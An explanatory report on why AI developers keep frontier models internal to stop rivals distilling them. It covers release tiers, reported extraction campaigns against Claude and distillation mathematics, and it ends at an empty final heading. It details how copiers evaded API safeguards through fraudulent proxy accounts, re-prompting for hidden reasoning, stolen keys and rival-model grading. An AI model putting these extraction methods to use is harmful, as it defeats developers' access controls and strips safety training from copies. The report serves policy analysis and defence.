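# Keeping the strongest AI models internal to stop rivals copying them

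## What it means to keep an AI model internal, and why copying is a reason to do it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and earn money by letting others use them. Keeping a model internal means that only its developer uses it. Staff may run it for research, writing code or training other models. One reason to keep a model internal is to prevent copying, because anyone who can ask a model questions can save its answers and train another model on them for much less than the original model cost to develop.

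A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the size of a leading model's weights file at several terabytes and the cost of producing it at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without the developer. Most leading companies therefore keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests and receive the model's answers. Many models also write a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. The developer can show it to the customer or hide it.

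### How an answer becomes training data

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at business analysis. Its program sends a rival's API the request "A shop's sales fell by 12 percent in March while visits rose by 5 percent. What went wrong? Show the full reasoning." The teacher divides 0.88 by 1.05, gets about 0.84, and answers that sales per visit fell by about 16 percent, so the shop should look at its prices or stock rather than its advertising. The program saves the request, reasoning and answer as one record. During training, the student receives the request as input, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's reasoning and answer a more probable output.

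A single record barely changes the model being trained, so a copier needs a great many. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes training sets built from such triplets of prompt, answer and reasoning. Each request can look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example, a request for an expert data analyst's insights with the reasoning written out in full. Such a request becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variants arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

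The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In 2015 the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained small models to match a larger model's whole probability distribution. In a language model, the teacher gives a probability p(w) to every possible next token w (a word or a fragment of one) at each position, and the student gives its own probability q(w). Training minimises −Σ p(w) log q(w), summed over all tokens, so every position carries information about thousands of alternatives. An API customer normally sees only the token the teacher produced, w*, and can minimise only −log q(w*). If the teacher draws its tokens from p, the two quantities are equal on average, but a single draw is a noisy estimate, so the copier needs more samples. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in the newsletter Interconnects in February 2026 that the 2015 method does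 not work through an API, and that what people now call distillation is better described as making synthetic training data.

Distillation speeds up or replaces some phases of training, but the copier must still build and run a training process. A copier cannot steal a whole model this way, as Toner told the senators. Lambert also notes that training on a strong teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case.

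### Authorised and illicit distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google distils its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models because customers want models that are cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company, or when the teacher is an openly published model whose licence permits it. In both cases, the student's developer may have access to the teacher's probabilities and internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) as well as its text.

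Illicit distillation is covert, large-scale distillation of a company's model without its permission. The Forum calls it adversarial distillation, and Anthropic calls the campaigns distillation attacks. The copier usually has only the model's outputs, often obtained in breach of the terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges in such campaigns to three Chinese companies. The Forum worries mainly about safety, because a student model can learn a skill such as finding software flaws from its teacher without receiving the training that makes the teacher refuse to help a criminal.

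The line between the two is clear in extreme cases and blurred in between. Academics routinely train on the outputs of commercial models, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this so long as they do not build a competing product. Lambert says that all synthetic data from a model one does not own is arguably distillation. He adds that terms of service have barred competitive use for years, yet no company has acted against the smaller model builders. The two practices therefore differ in permission and purpose but use the same method, and the method is all a developer can see in its API traffic.

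### The scale of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the options for releasing a model into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open levels make outside research and audits easier but misuse harder to control. When the concern is copying, the closed end needs finer divisions, because what matters is which outputs reach people outside the company. The steps below run from most to least open.

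1. With open weights, anyone can download the model. An outsider can collect everything the model contains, including the full probabilities that the 2015 method needs, and has no need to imitate what is already on disk. A fully open release adds the training data and code.

2. With an open API, any paying customer can send requests. An outsider can collect as many pairs of request and answer as the budget allows, plus the reasoning traces if the developer shows them. The weights stay with the developer, who can log traffic, limit its rate and close accounts. Researchers call this structured access.

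3. An API with hidden reasoning returns the final answer without the full trace. In the shop example, the copier would receive the 16 percent but not the division that led to it. Most companies with reasoning models already do this, according to the Forum, and copiers respond by prompting the model to write its reasoning out anew. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) ties the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. The estimate is the company's own, and a company can count only the extraction it notices. Final answers remain available at this step in any case.

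4. Some companies could offer access only through finished products, such as a chat window, a coding assistant or a service for chemists. The developer decides what the model works on and what form the result takes. An outsider can still save the results, but gets fewer of them, and has less freedom to choose the questions that would teach a student most. Lambert expected companies to retreat to this step if they came to see copying as an extreme risk, and doubted that any leading lab would do so soon.

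5. A weaker public version is a smaller model, or the same model with some abilities blocked, sold to everyone while the full one stays back. Outsiders can collect only what the weaker version produces. That may still be a good deal, since a small model distilled from the withheld one has inherited part of its skill.

6. Under vetted access, only customers or agencies that the developer or a government has approved can use the full model, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Everyone else collects nothing from it directly. The leak to worry about is an approved user who shares a password or a screen, which Solaiman lists among the weaknesses of any gated release.

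7. With internal use only, no outsider can send a request. What remains to collect is what the company publishes, for instance the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude. At the far end of this step, Solaiman notes, most of the developer's own employees may not know that the model exists. Theft of the weights is still possible, and so is the loss of research ideas when staff change employers.

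A company can offer different models at different levels of access, or change the level for a single model over time. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied the risks. Restricting access again is harder, because a developer that closes an API cannot recall the answers customers have saved. A formal release also does not guarantee that people can use a model. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the decision to make a component available from the resources and skills people need to work with it. A very large open model is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it. Developers have made most of these choices alone, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators administer the access tiers instead.

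### Why governments care about copied answers

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power available there for training advanced models. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

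Developers spend computing power on experiments, many of which fail, and on the training runs that follow, and the finished model's answers reflect all of that work. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a policy institute, cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have spent over $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. A rival who trains on their models' answers gets part of the benefit for the price of the API calls. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and thinks getting around a ban on API access is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

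People disagree about how large that part is. Anthropic argued in February that the rapid advances of the Chinese labs it named depend in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic is the injured party and has long supported export controls, and people with less at stake are more cautious. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions on the copiers, concedes that the public record does not show how important distillation is to any particular lab.

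A developer that copies a model still needs chips to train the student. The best current models also need reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and the student has to generate its own attempts. Lambert says that generating them takes up most of the computing. Anthropic likewise says that copying at scale requires advanced chips, and concludes that distillation strengthens the case for export controls.

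The White House has treated copying as a matter for the government since April 2026, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing foreign entities of industrial-scale copying and promising to help American companies detect it, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). But in the same memo, which Asia Times quotes, Kratsios acknowledged that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

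### What withholding protects and what it costs

A company that withholds its best model is protecting its lead, the number of months that model is ahead of a rival's. In *Cut Off*, an essay from spring 2026, Leicht puts followers such as DeepSeek six to nine months behind. Leicht explains that if a rival can distil a new model (train its own model on the new one's answers) within six months, the developer has six months to earn back everything it spent on research. If the developer keeps the model internal, the rival has no answers to train on and has to find another way to catch up, which may take longer.

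Keeping a model internal also has four drawbacks. The company loses the revenue its best product would have earned. It loses safety evidence, because some harms show up only once many people use a system. Outside researchers and auditors cannot test the model, which weakens oversight. The public and governments also know less about how far AI has come. Toner sees the last two as partly avoidable. Test results, safety arguments and data on how much AI research a lab has automated overlap very little with the trade secrets a rival wants, so a company could disclose them and still keep the model to itself. Toner warned Congress that companies must not use protecting intellectual property as an excuse for silence about risks.

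Developers seldom keep a model internal only to prevent copying. Leicht also lists the fear that criminals will use a strong model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, the shortage of computing power, and the US government's growing interest in deciding who gets access. The shortage matters because every additional user of a large model takes up chips that the developer could use for something else. Another motive is the worry that developers cannot control their newest models. This worry dominated the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI that Mills (2026) described in November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

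These motives can each justify keeping a model internal, but they imply different release dates. A company that fears cyberattacks can release the model once defenders have fixed the flaws it finds, and one that is short of chips can release it when new data centres open. A company that fears copying has reason to wait until rivals have a model as good, or until it has a better one to hold back.

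## What rivals take through an API, and what closing access stops

How long a company should hold a model back depends partly on what rivals could take from it if the company sold access to it. Most of the evidence comes from copying campaigns that American developers say they caught between late 2024 and the summer of 2026. Anthropic has published the most detail, and much of the evidence therefore comes from one company's logs.

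### The stages of an extraction campaign

Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so Chinese labs that want to copy them go through proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere under false identities and pass on their customers' requests. In February 2026 Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Wildeford and Bearman point out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the proxies earn money on every request and so have a reason to keep opening accounts.

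Copiers also need prompts, mostly for coding, data analysis and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a job of many steps by itself. They can write these prompts themselves or take them from their own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers the answers as if Kimi had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. A lab that does this gets real problems from working programmers, which are hard to invent.

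The copier then collects the answers, along with as much of the hidden reasoning as it can recover. Xiaomi stored its own users' sessions with its MiMo models and later replayed them through Claude. Most of the replaying started just as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to gather sessions.

Raw answers contain mistakes and clutter, so rivals filter them before training. Over ten days in June, Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used 770,609 exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already captured from Claude. The student model is then trained on the cleaned records, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic says Alibaba used such records for three successive versions of its Qwen models.

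A copier can also use a rival's model as a grader. Suppose the student answers the question about the shop's falling sales twice, blaming advertising the first time and prices the second. The copier sends both answers to the teacher with a marking scheme that gives most of the points for noticing that visits rose. The teacher gives the advertising answer 2 out of 10 and the prices answer 9 out of 10. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to reason as it did in the better answer. The student learns from its own attempts, with the teacher supplying only scores. Anthropic caught DeepSeek sending grading tasks like this in the campaign Anthropic disclosed in February.

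Some labs also used Claude as a research assistant. Alibaba's staff had it help build practice tasks for reinforcement learning and worked with it on model architecture. SenseTime's staff had it write their distillation software and start and monitor training runs. This help is useful even if Claude's outputs never enter a training set. It is also the easiest thing for a rival to replace, since any good coding model can provide it.

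### The campaigns and the replies

The 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) that Anthropic disclosed in February came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the company described campaigns by seven labs and gave counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges. Each daily average below is the count divided by the campaign's length in days, which for Alibaba and Moonshot is assumed to be the full three months.

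| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million | not known |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million | not known |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 | not known |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
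| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

An exchange is a rough unit because a coding agent sends a new request after every step, so a single task can produce dozens of exchanges. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning data it already had.

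Anthropic's figures for Alibaba also rose sharply over the summer. In a letter dated 10 June, which Reuters saw, the company counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If the September total counts the same kind of traffic, at least 122 million more exchanges took place by the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. In that case, either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after 5 June or Anthropic's June count missed much of the traffic.

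Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still monitoring MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. A developer that releases its best model can therefore expect rivals to start collecting its answers within a day.

Other American companies have reported similar activity in less detail. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically, through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google said that extraction attempts on its Gemini models had increased over the previous year. Lawfare reported that one attack involved 100,000 queries, about as many as Alibaba sent to Claude in an average hour and a half.

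On 8 September 2026 the US government made the same accusation in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which named six Chinese companies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say that the six took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer this awareness and do not document it.

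The most disputed charge concerns Kimi K3, a very large model that Moonshot released in July. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3, and researchers disagreed over whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time to do it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The agencies repeated the charge in September, but Anthropic's report from the same month does not support it. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the attempt on Fable it described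 was by Zhipu. The Moonshot traffic it described went overwhelmingly to its Opus models, the tier below.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June and had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by publication. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's Commerce Ministry answered the charge about Kimi K3 in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry said that the Americans had no evidence and applied a double standard, that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for the accusation to make sense, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. After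 the September advisory, it called the allegations unfounded and threatened to retaliate against any resulting measures, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

The ministry's point about timing is weak if a copier can start collecting within a day of a release. Its point about American companies has some support. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model of its own. But Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use the model.

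### What the answers cost

If each answer in Alibaba's campaign ran to 2,000 tokens, its 151 million exchanges produced about 300 billion output tokens. At an assumed Anthropic price of $25 per million output tokens for the Opus models Alibaba targeted, the bill would be roughly $7.5 million.

The price and the answer length are both assumptions. Fortune's July comparison gives a price only for Fable, $50 per million output tokens, which is a sensible upper bound for Opus. The length of the answers matters more. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated the size of the February campaigns by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long coding sessions. SecureWorld paraphrases the agencies as describing "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which fits an average closer to 1,000.

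| Tokens per answer | Total tokens | Cost at $25 per million | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 trillion | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | $38 million | $76 million |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | $94 million | $189 million |

These sums leave out input charges, which can be large when a coding agent resends a long file at every step. They are also based on the list price, and a copier may pay less. The agencies describe proxies that resell access for a fraction of that price, and Anthropic says that proxies use stolen cards and API keys, in which case somebody else pays. The copier still has to pay for its own staff and the chips used to train the student.

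Even the highest figure in the table is about 1 percent of the $18 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent on research computing since 2024, by the estimate mentioned earlier. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would have cost about $1.2 million on the 2,000-token assumption, and the company raised $2 billion in May alone, according to Fortune. Doubling API prices would hardly affect a copier with this much money, and it would also double what honest customers pay.

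The agencies make a related point about DeepSeek, whose reported $5.6 million cost for training its V3 model drew wide attention in early 2025. They call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. If that cost means the API bill, the omission may be small. The two weeks of DeepSeek traffic that Anthropic measured in July 2026 would cost about $0.6 million on the same assumptions. The omission is large only if the cost also includes what the American labs spent developing their models.

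### How much the answers help

The agencies and Lambert disagree about how much distillation matters to the Chinese companies. The agencies wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. Lambert wrote in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in these labs' ability to refine a model after its initial training, and that it would be hard to measure how many months it gained them.

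Lambert's case rested partly on volume. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team that few others in the company knew about. Lambert took the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns more seriously and estimated that they totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considered a set ten times that size very reasonable. The later campaigns were substantial by that measure. DeepSeek sent about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, and Alibaba's campaign comes to 15 times the Olmo 3 set even if the answers were short.

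Lambert's other two reasons do not depend on volume: a teacher's answers are hard to use well, and reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts. Using a rival's model as a grader partly solves the second problem. But the student's developer must still pay to generate the attempts, and Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had run live reinforcement learning through so many scattered accounts.

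Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the copiers, concede that the size of the transfer is unclear and disputed. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because nobody can compare Qwen or Kimi with a version trained without Claude's answers.

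Lambert concedes that the gains are very uneven. A lab with no training pipeline for some skill can improve enormously by distilling a little data from the model that is best at it. If that is right, withholding a new model protects its developer most when the model can do something no public model can, and much less when it is somewhat better at things that several companies already sell.

### The missing attacks on restricted models

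The most direct evidence for withholding models is a single sentence in Anthropic's September report. The company reported that every attack it had found since February targeted models on general sale, and that it had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

One would expect this finding if restricting access works, and it also follows almost directly from how the campaigns operate. A proxy service depends on opening thousands of accounts, and nobody can simply sign up for Mythos, so a rival could not have run the usual kind of campaign against it. The finding is therefore good evidence that vetting customers prevents bulk extraction, but much weaker evidence that no answers from Mythos have reached a rival.

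Anthropic's detectors look for high volume, repetitive prompts and coordinated accounts. If a contractor at an approved company quietly saved a few thousand answers, none of those signs would appear. Having few users gives a copier fewer ways in and makes each customer easier to watch, but it also means that a modest rate of leakage would produce few cases for Anthropic to notice. If the jump in the Alibaba count came from traffic Anthropic had missed, then it can overlook a great deal even on models it was monitoring.

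Fable is a useful comparison because anyone can buy access to it. Anthropic says that it too attracted little extraction, and that Zhipu gave up on it and moved to less protected models. If so, strong safeguards on a public model stopped much of the copying that withholding it would have stopped, and the absence of attacks on Mythos is a weaker argument for withholding models. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, the safeguards failed and the case for withholding is stronger. The public evidence does not settle whether Anthropic or the agencies are right. Fable's high price may also have deterred copiers, though judging by the sums above, price seldom does.

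A clean record for Mythos suits Anthropic, which has urged governments to act against distillation and has restricted Mythos to selected users. Outsiders would need Anthropic's logs to check that record. The models that SecureWorld lists from the agencies' advisory are also all public, but the agencies relied partly on the companies' own disclosures, so their list adds little independent evidence.

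A withheld model can also lose its lead without anyone copying it. In the June letter, Anthropic argued that distillation was helping China approach the abilities of Mythos Preview, although the campaign it described had targeted weaker models. Keeping Mythos from the public prevents rivals from learning from its answers, but they can still learn from those weaker models.

### What stays open when the API closes

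Rivals can get a model's answers without querying it themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that sat between the users and the model. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including its own. Anthropic concludes that the service exists to collect its customers' exchanges. No such transcripts exist if a model stays strictly internal, but they can exist under vetted access, because an approved company may use the model through software from a supplier that keeps its own logs. People often do not know where their requests go. Anthropic found that someone probably affiliated with the Chinese military had asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage, and that Moonshot had passed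 the request to an American company.

Approved customers can also have their credentials stolen. In a case unrelated to distillation, criminals stole AI keys from companies' software suppliers and used one for roughly three weeks. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A copier with a stolen key could collect roughly 18,000 exchanges in three weeks at that rate, or about 36 million tokens if each answer has 2,000. That is 0.2% of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, so a single leak of this size could not replace a campaign. But a large company's key might allow far heavier use, and 18,000 well-chosen exchanges could still be valuable. Anthropic says copiers also use models to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and need tens of thousands of them.

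Even if a developer closes its API, rivals can still train on the research papers, proofs and software that it publishes from its internal model. But these are few, the developer chooses them, and they seldom include the failed attempts and step-by-step reasoning that copiers work hard to get. They may mainly help a rival by showing that a problem can be solved, so its researchers know where to use their own computing power.

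Staff who move to a competitor take with them knowledge of which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. The competitor can apply that knowledge to a model of any size without having any of the original model's outputs. Keeping a model internal doesn't prevent this, because the people who built it know the most about it.

A rival that stole a model's weights would get all its abilities at once, including some that millions of API exchanges might not transfer, and would need only enough chips to run it. Closing the API does not protect the weights from insiders or state hackers, and it may make them try harder because the model's answers are no longer for sale. Just Security describes how Chinese firms found a new workaround for each American restriction on chips, from stockpiling to smuggling to renting computers abroad, and treats distillation as one more step in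 that series. A company that withholds a model to protect its lead therefore also has to spend more on guarding the weights.

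## Holding back a large teacher model and releasing smaller models trained on it

A company can keep its largest model (the teacher) internal, train a smaller model (the student) on its outputs, and offer only the student through an API. Customers get a fast, cheap model with part of the teacher's ability, and rivals can query only the student. How well this protects the company's lead depends on how much ability is lost when the student is trained on the teacher's outputs, and how much more is lost when a rival trains its own model on the student's.

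### How a student learns from its teacher

A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, controlled this conversion with a setting called the temperature, τ. If the teacher's score for a word w is z(w), its probability is

p(w) = exp(z(w)/τ) / Σ exp(z(v)/τ)

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher one brings them closer together. The student's probabilities q(w) come from its own scores in the same way. Training minimises the loss given earlier, now multiplied by τ²,

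L = −τ² Σ p(w) log q(w)

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Raising the temperature weakens each adjustment to the student by roughly 1/τ², and the factor τ² makes up for that.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the models must finish the sentence "Sales per visit fell, so the shop should first check its ...". The teacher gives "prices", "stock" and "advertising" scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the student gives them 2, 0 and 1.

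| | prices | stock | advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, τ = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Student, τ = 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Teacher, τ = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, τ = 2 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |

At a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.867 × 0.408 + 0.117 × 2.408 + 0.016 × 1.408 = 0.658, where the second number in each product is −log q(w). A student that matched the teacher exactly would have a loss of 0.441, so the loss can fall by at most 0.217. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

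Training moves the student's score for each word in proportion to p(w) − q(w), the teacher's probability minus the student's. It pushes "prices" up by 0.202, "stock" up by 0.027 and "advertising" down by 0.229. At a temperature of 2, the push on "stock" is about four times as strong, while the push on "prices" grows by a little over half. A higher temperature therefore gives more weight to the teacher's less likely words.

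Those small probabilities can carry a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set. When they also trained it to match a larger network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, close to the larger network's 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected one setting, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It could do this because the larger network's probabilities for images of other digits showed how much each one resembled a 3.

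A student can also learn from the teacher's written answers alone. Kim and Rush developed this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They trained a teacher, had it search for its most probable translation of each training sentence, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. In the shop example, such a search would always return "prices". Training on that one word pushes "stock" down by 0.090, although the teacher gives "stock" a higher probability than the student does. A copier could correct this by asking the same question a thousand times and getting back roughly 867 "prices", 117 "stock" and 16 "advertising", but it would need that many queries to estimate just three probabilities.

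### What the developer keeps from rivals

The teacher's probabilities also allow on-policy distillation, a kind of training that takes less compute, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher grades every word of it. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of labs' technical reports, DeepSeek used this method for its V4 model. V4's training minimised the divergence in the reverse direction, Σ q(w) log(q(w)/p(w)). In the shop example, this comes to −0.176 for "prices", −0.024 for "stock" and +0.669 for "advertising". Only "advertising" adds to the penalty, because the student gives it much too high a probability.

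A rival that has only text from an API cannot calculate these per-word scores. It can ask the model to grade whole answers, as DeepSeek did with Claude, but that gives it only one score per answer. Scoring every word can save a lot of compute. The Qwen3 team, which trained small students on a big teacher this way, reported better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the GPU hours.

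The developer also keeps the teacher's reasoning traces private, although this protection is less complete. A student trained on those traces will reason in a similar style, so a rival that gets the student to write out its reasoning recovers some of the teacher's method. Holding back the teacher therefore works better if the developer also protects the student's reasoning.

The teacher's answers to the hardest problems are probably the most valuable thing the developer holds back. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) compared students of weaker and stronger teachers and found that the stronger teachers' advantage came mainly from supplying more correct answers, and much less from better reasoning in each answer. A rival cannot collect correct solutions from a released student for problems that the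 student cannot solve.

Rivals can get around part of this by giving the student the same task many times. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) describe in the SemiAnalysis article *Scaling Laws* how labs have a model write many solutions to a programming task and keep only those that pass the tests. If the student solves a task once in 20 attempts, a copier needs about 20 requests for each correct solution. This works for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, but much less well for business advice or research plans. It doesn't work at all for problems the student never solves.

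A rival could try to catch up by using reinforcement learning on its own model, but *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives a reason to think this may not be enough. Its experiments on models with 7 billion parameters suggest that reinforcement learning does not enable a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve given enough attempts, while distillation from a stronger teacher adds new reasoning patterns. If the same holds for much larger models, a withheld teacher is hard to replace. But labs have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, and these experiments do not show what effect that has.

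### How much a better teacher helps

Most of what researchers know about the relation between teacher and student comes from controlled experiments on small models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities at a temperature of 1, which gave the best results. The researchers measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a lower loss means better predictions, and fitted this formula:

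L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. The student has N parameters and learns from D tokens. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on D tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants. The formula matches the measured losses to within about 1 percent.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or is trained on more data, so a large student with plenty of data comes close to its teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher and a large one with the same loss produce equally good students.

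The middle factors describe the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, L_T falls, but these factors rise because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Past some point, the rise is larger than the fall in L_T, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. In some runs, the student beat its teacher. The formula cannot reproduce this result because everything it adds to L_T is positive.

It is less clear whether the capacity gap matters for reasoning models. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently gain from larger teachers or from long reasoning traces. These models did better when trained on a mix of long and short reasoning, or of answers from larger and smaller teachers.

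Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the mathematics experiments and also measured the student's score before distillation, which the earlier work had not done. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, possibly because the students were already good at mathematics. The comparison between teachers had therefore mostly measured which one did less damage.

The next experiment used 15 reasoning tasks chosen so that the teachers led the students by more than 30 percentage points, and this time distillation usually helped. With teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation helped consistently still showed signs of a capacity gap. But where one teacher was much better than the other, as in sorting words and closing nested brackets, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's. Most of these results come from single runs on small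 test sets, so the advice to prefer a much stronger teacher is reasonable but not firmly established.

A developer can also train the student in stages. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that start with a weaker teacher and move to stronger ones as the student improves. The early teachers can be partly trained versions of the final teacher or cut-down copies of it. The developer has access to all of these, while a rival can use only the models that are sold. A company that sells small, medium and large versions, however, still gives rivals a rough series of increasingly strong teachers.

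### Copying a copy

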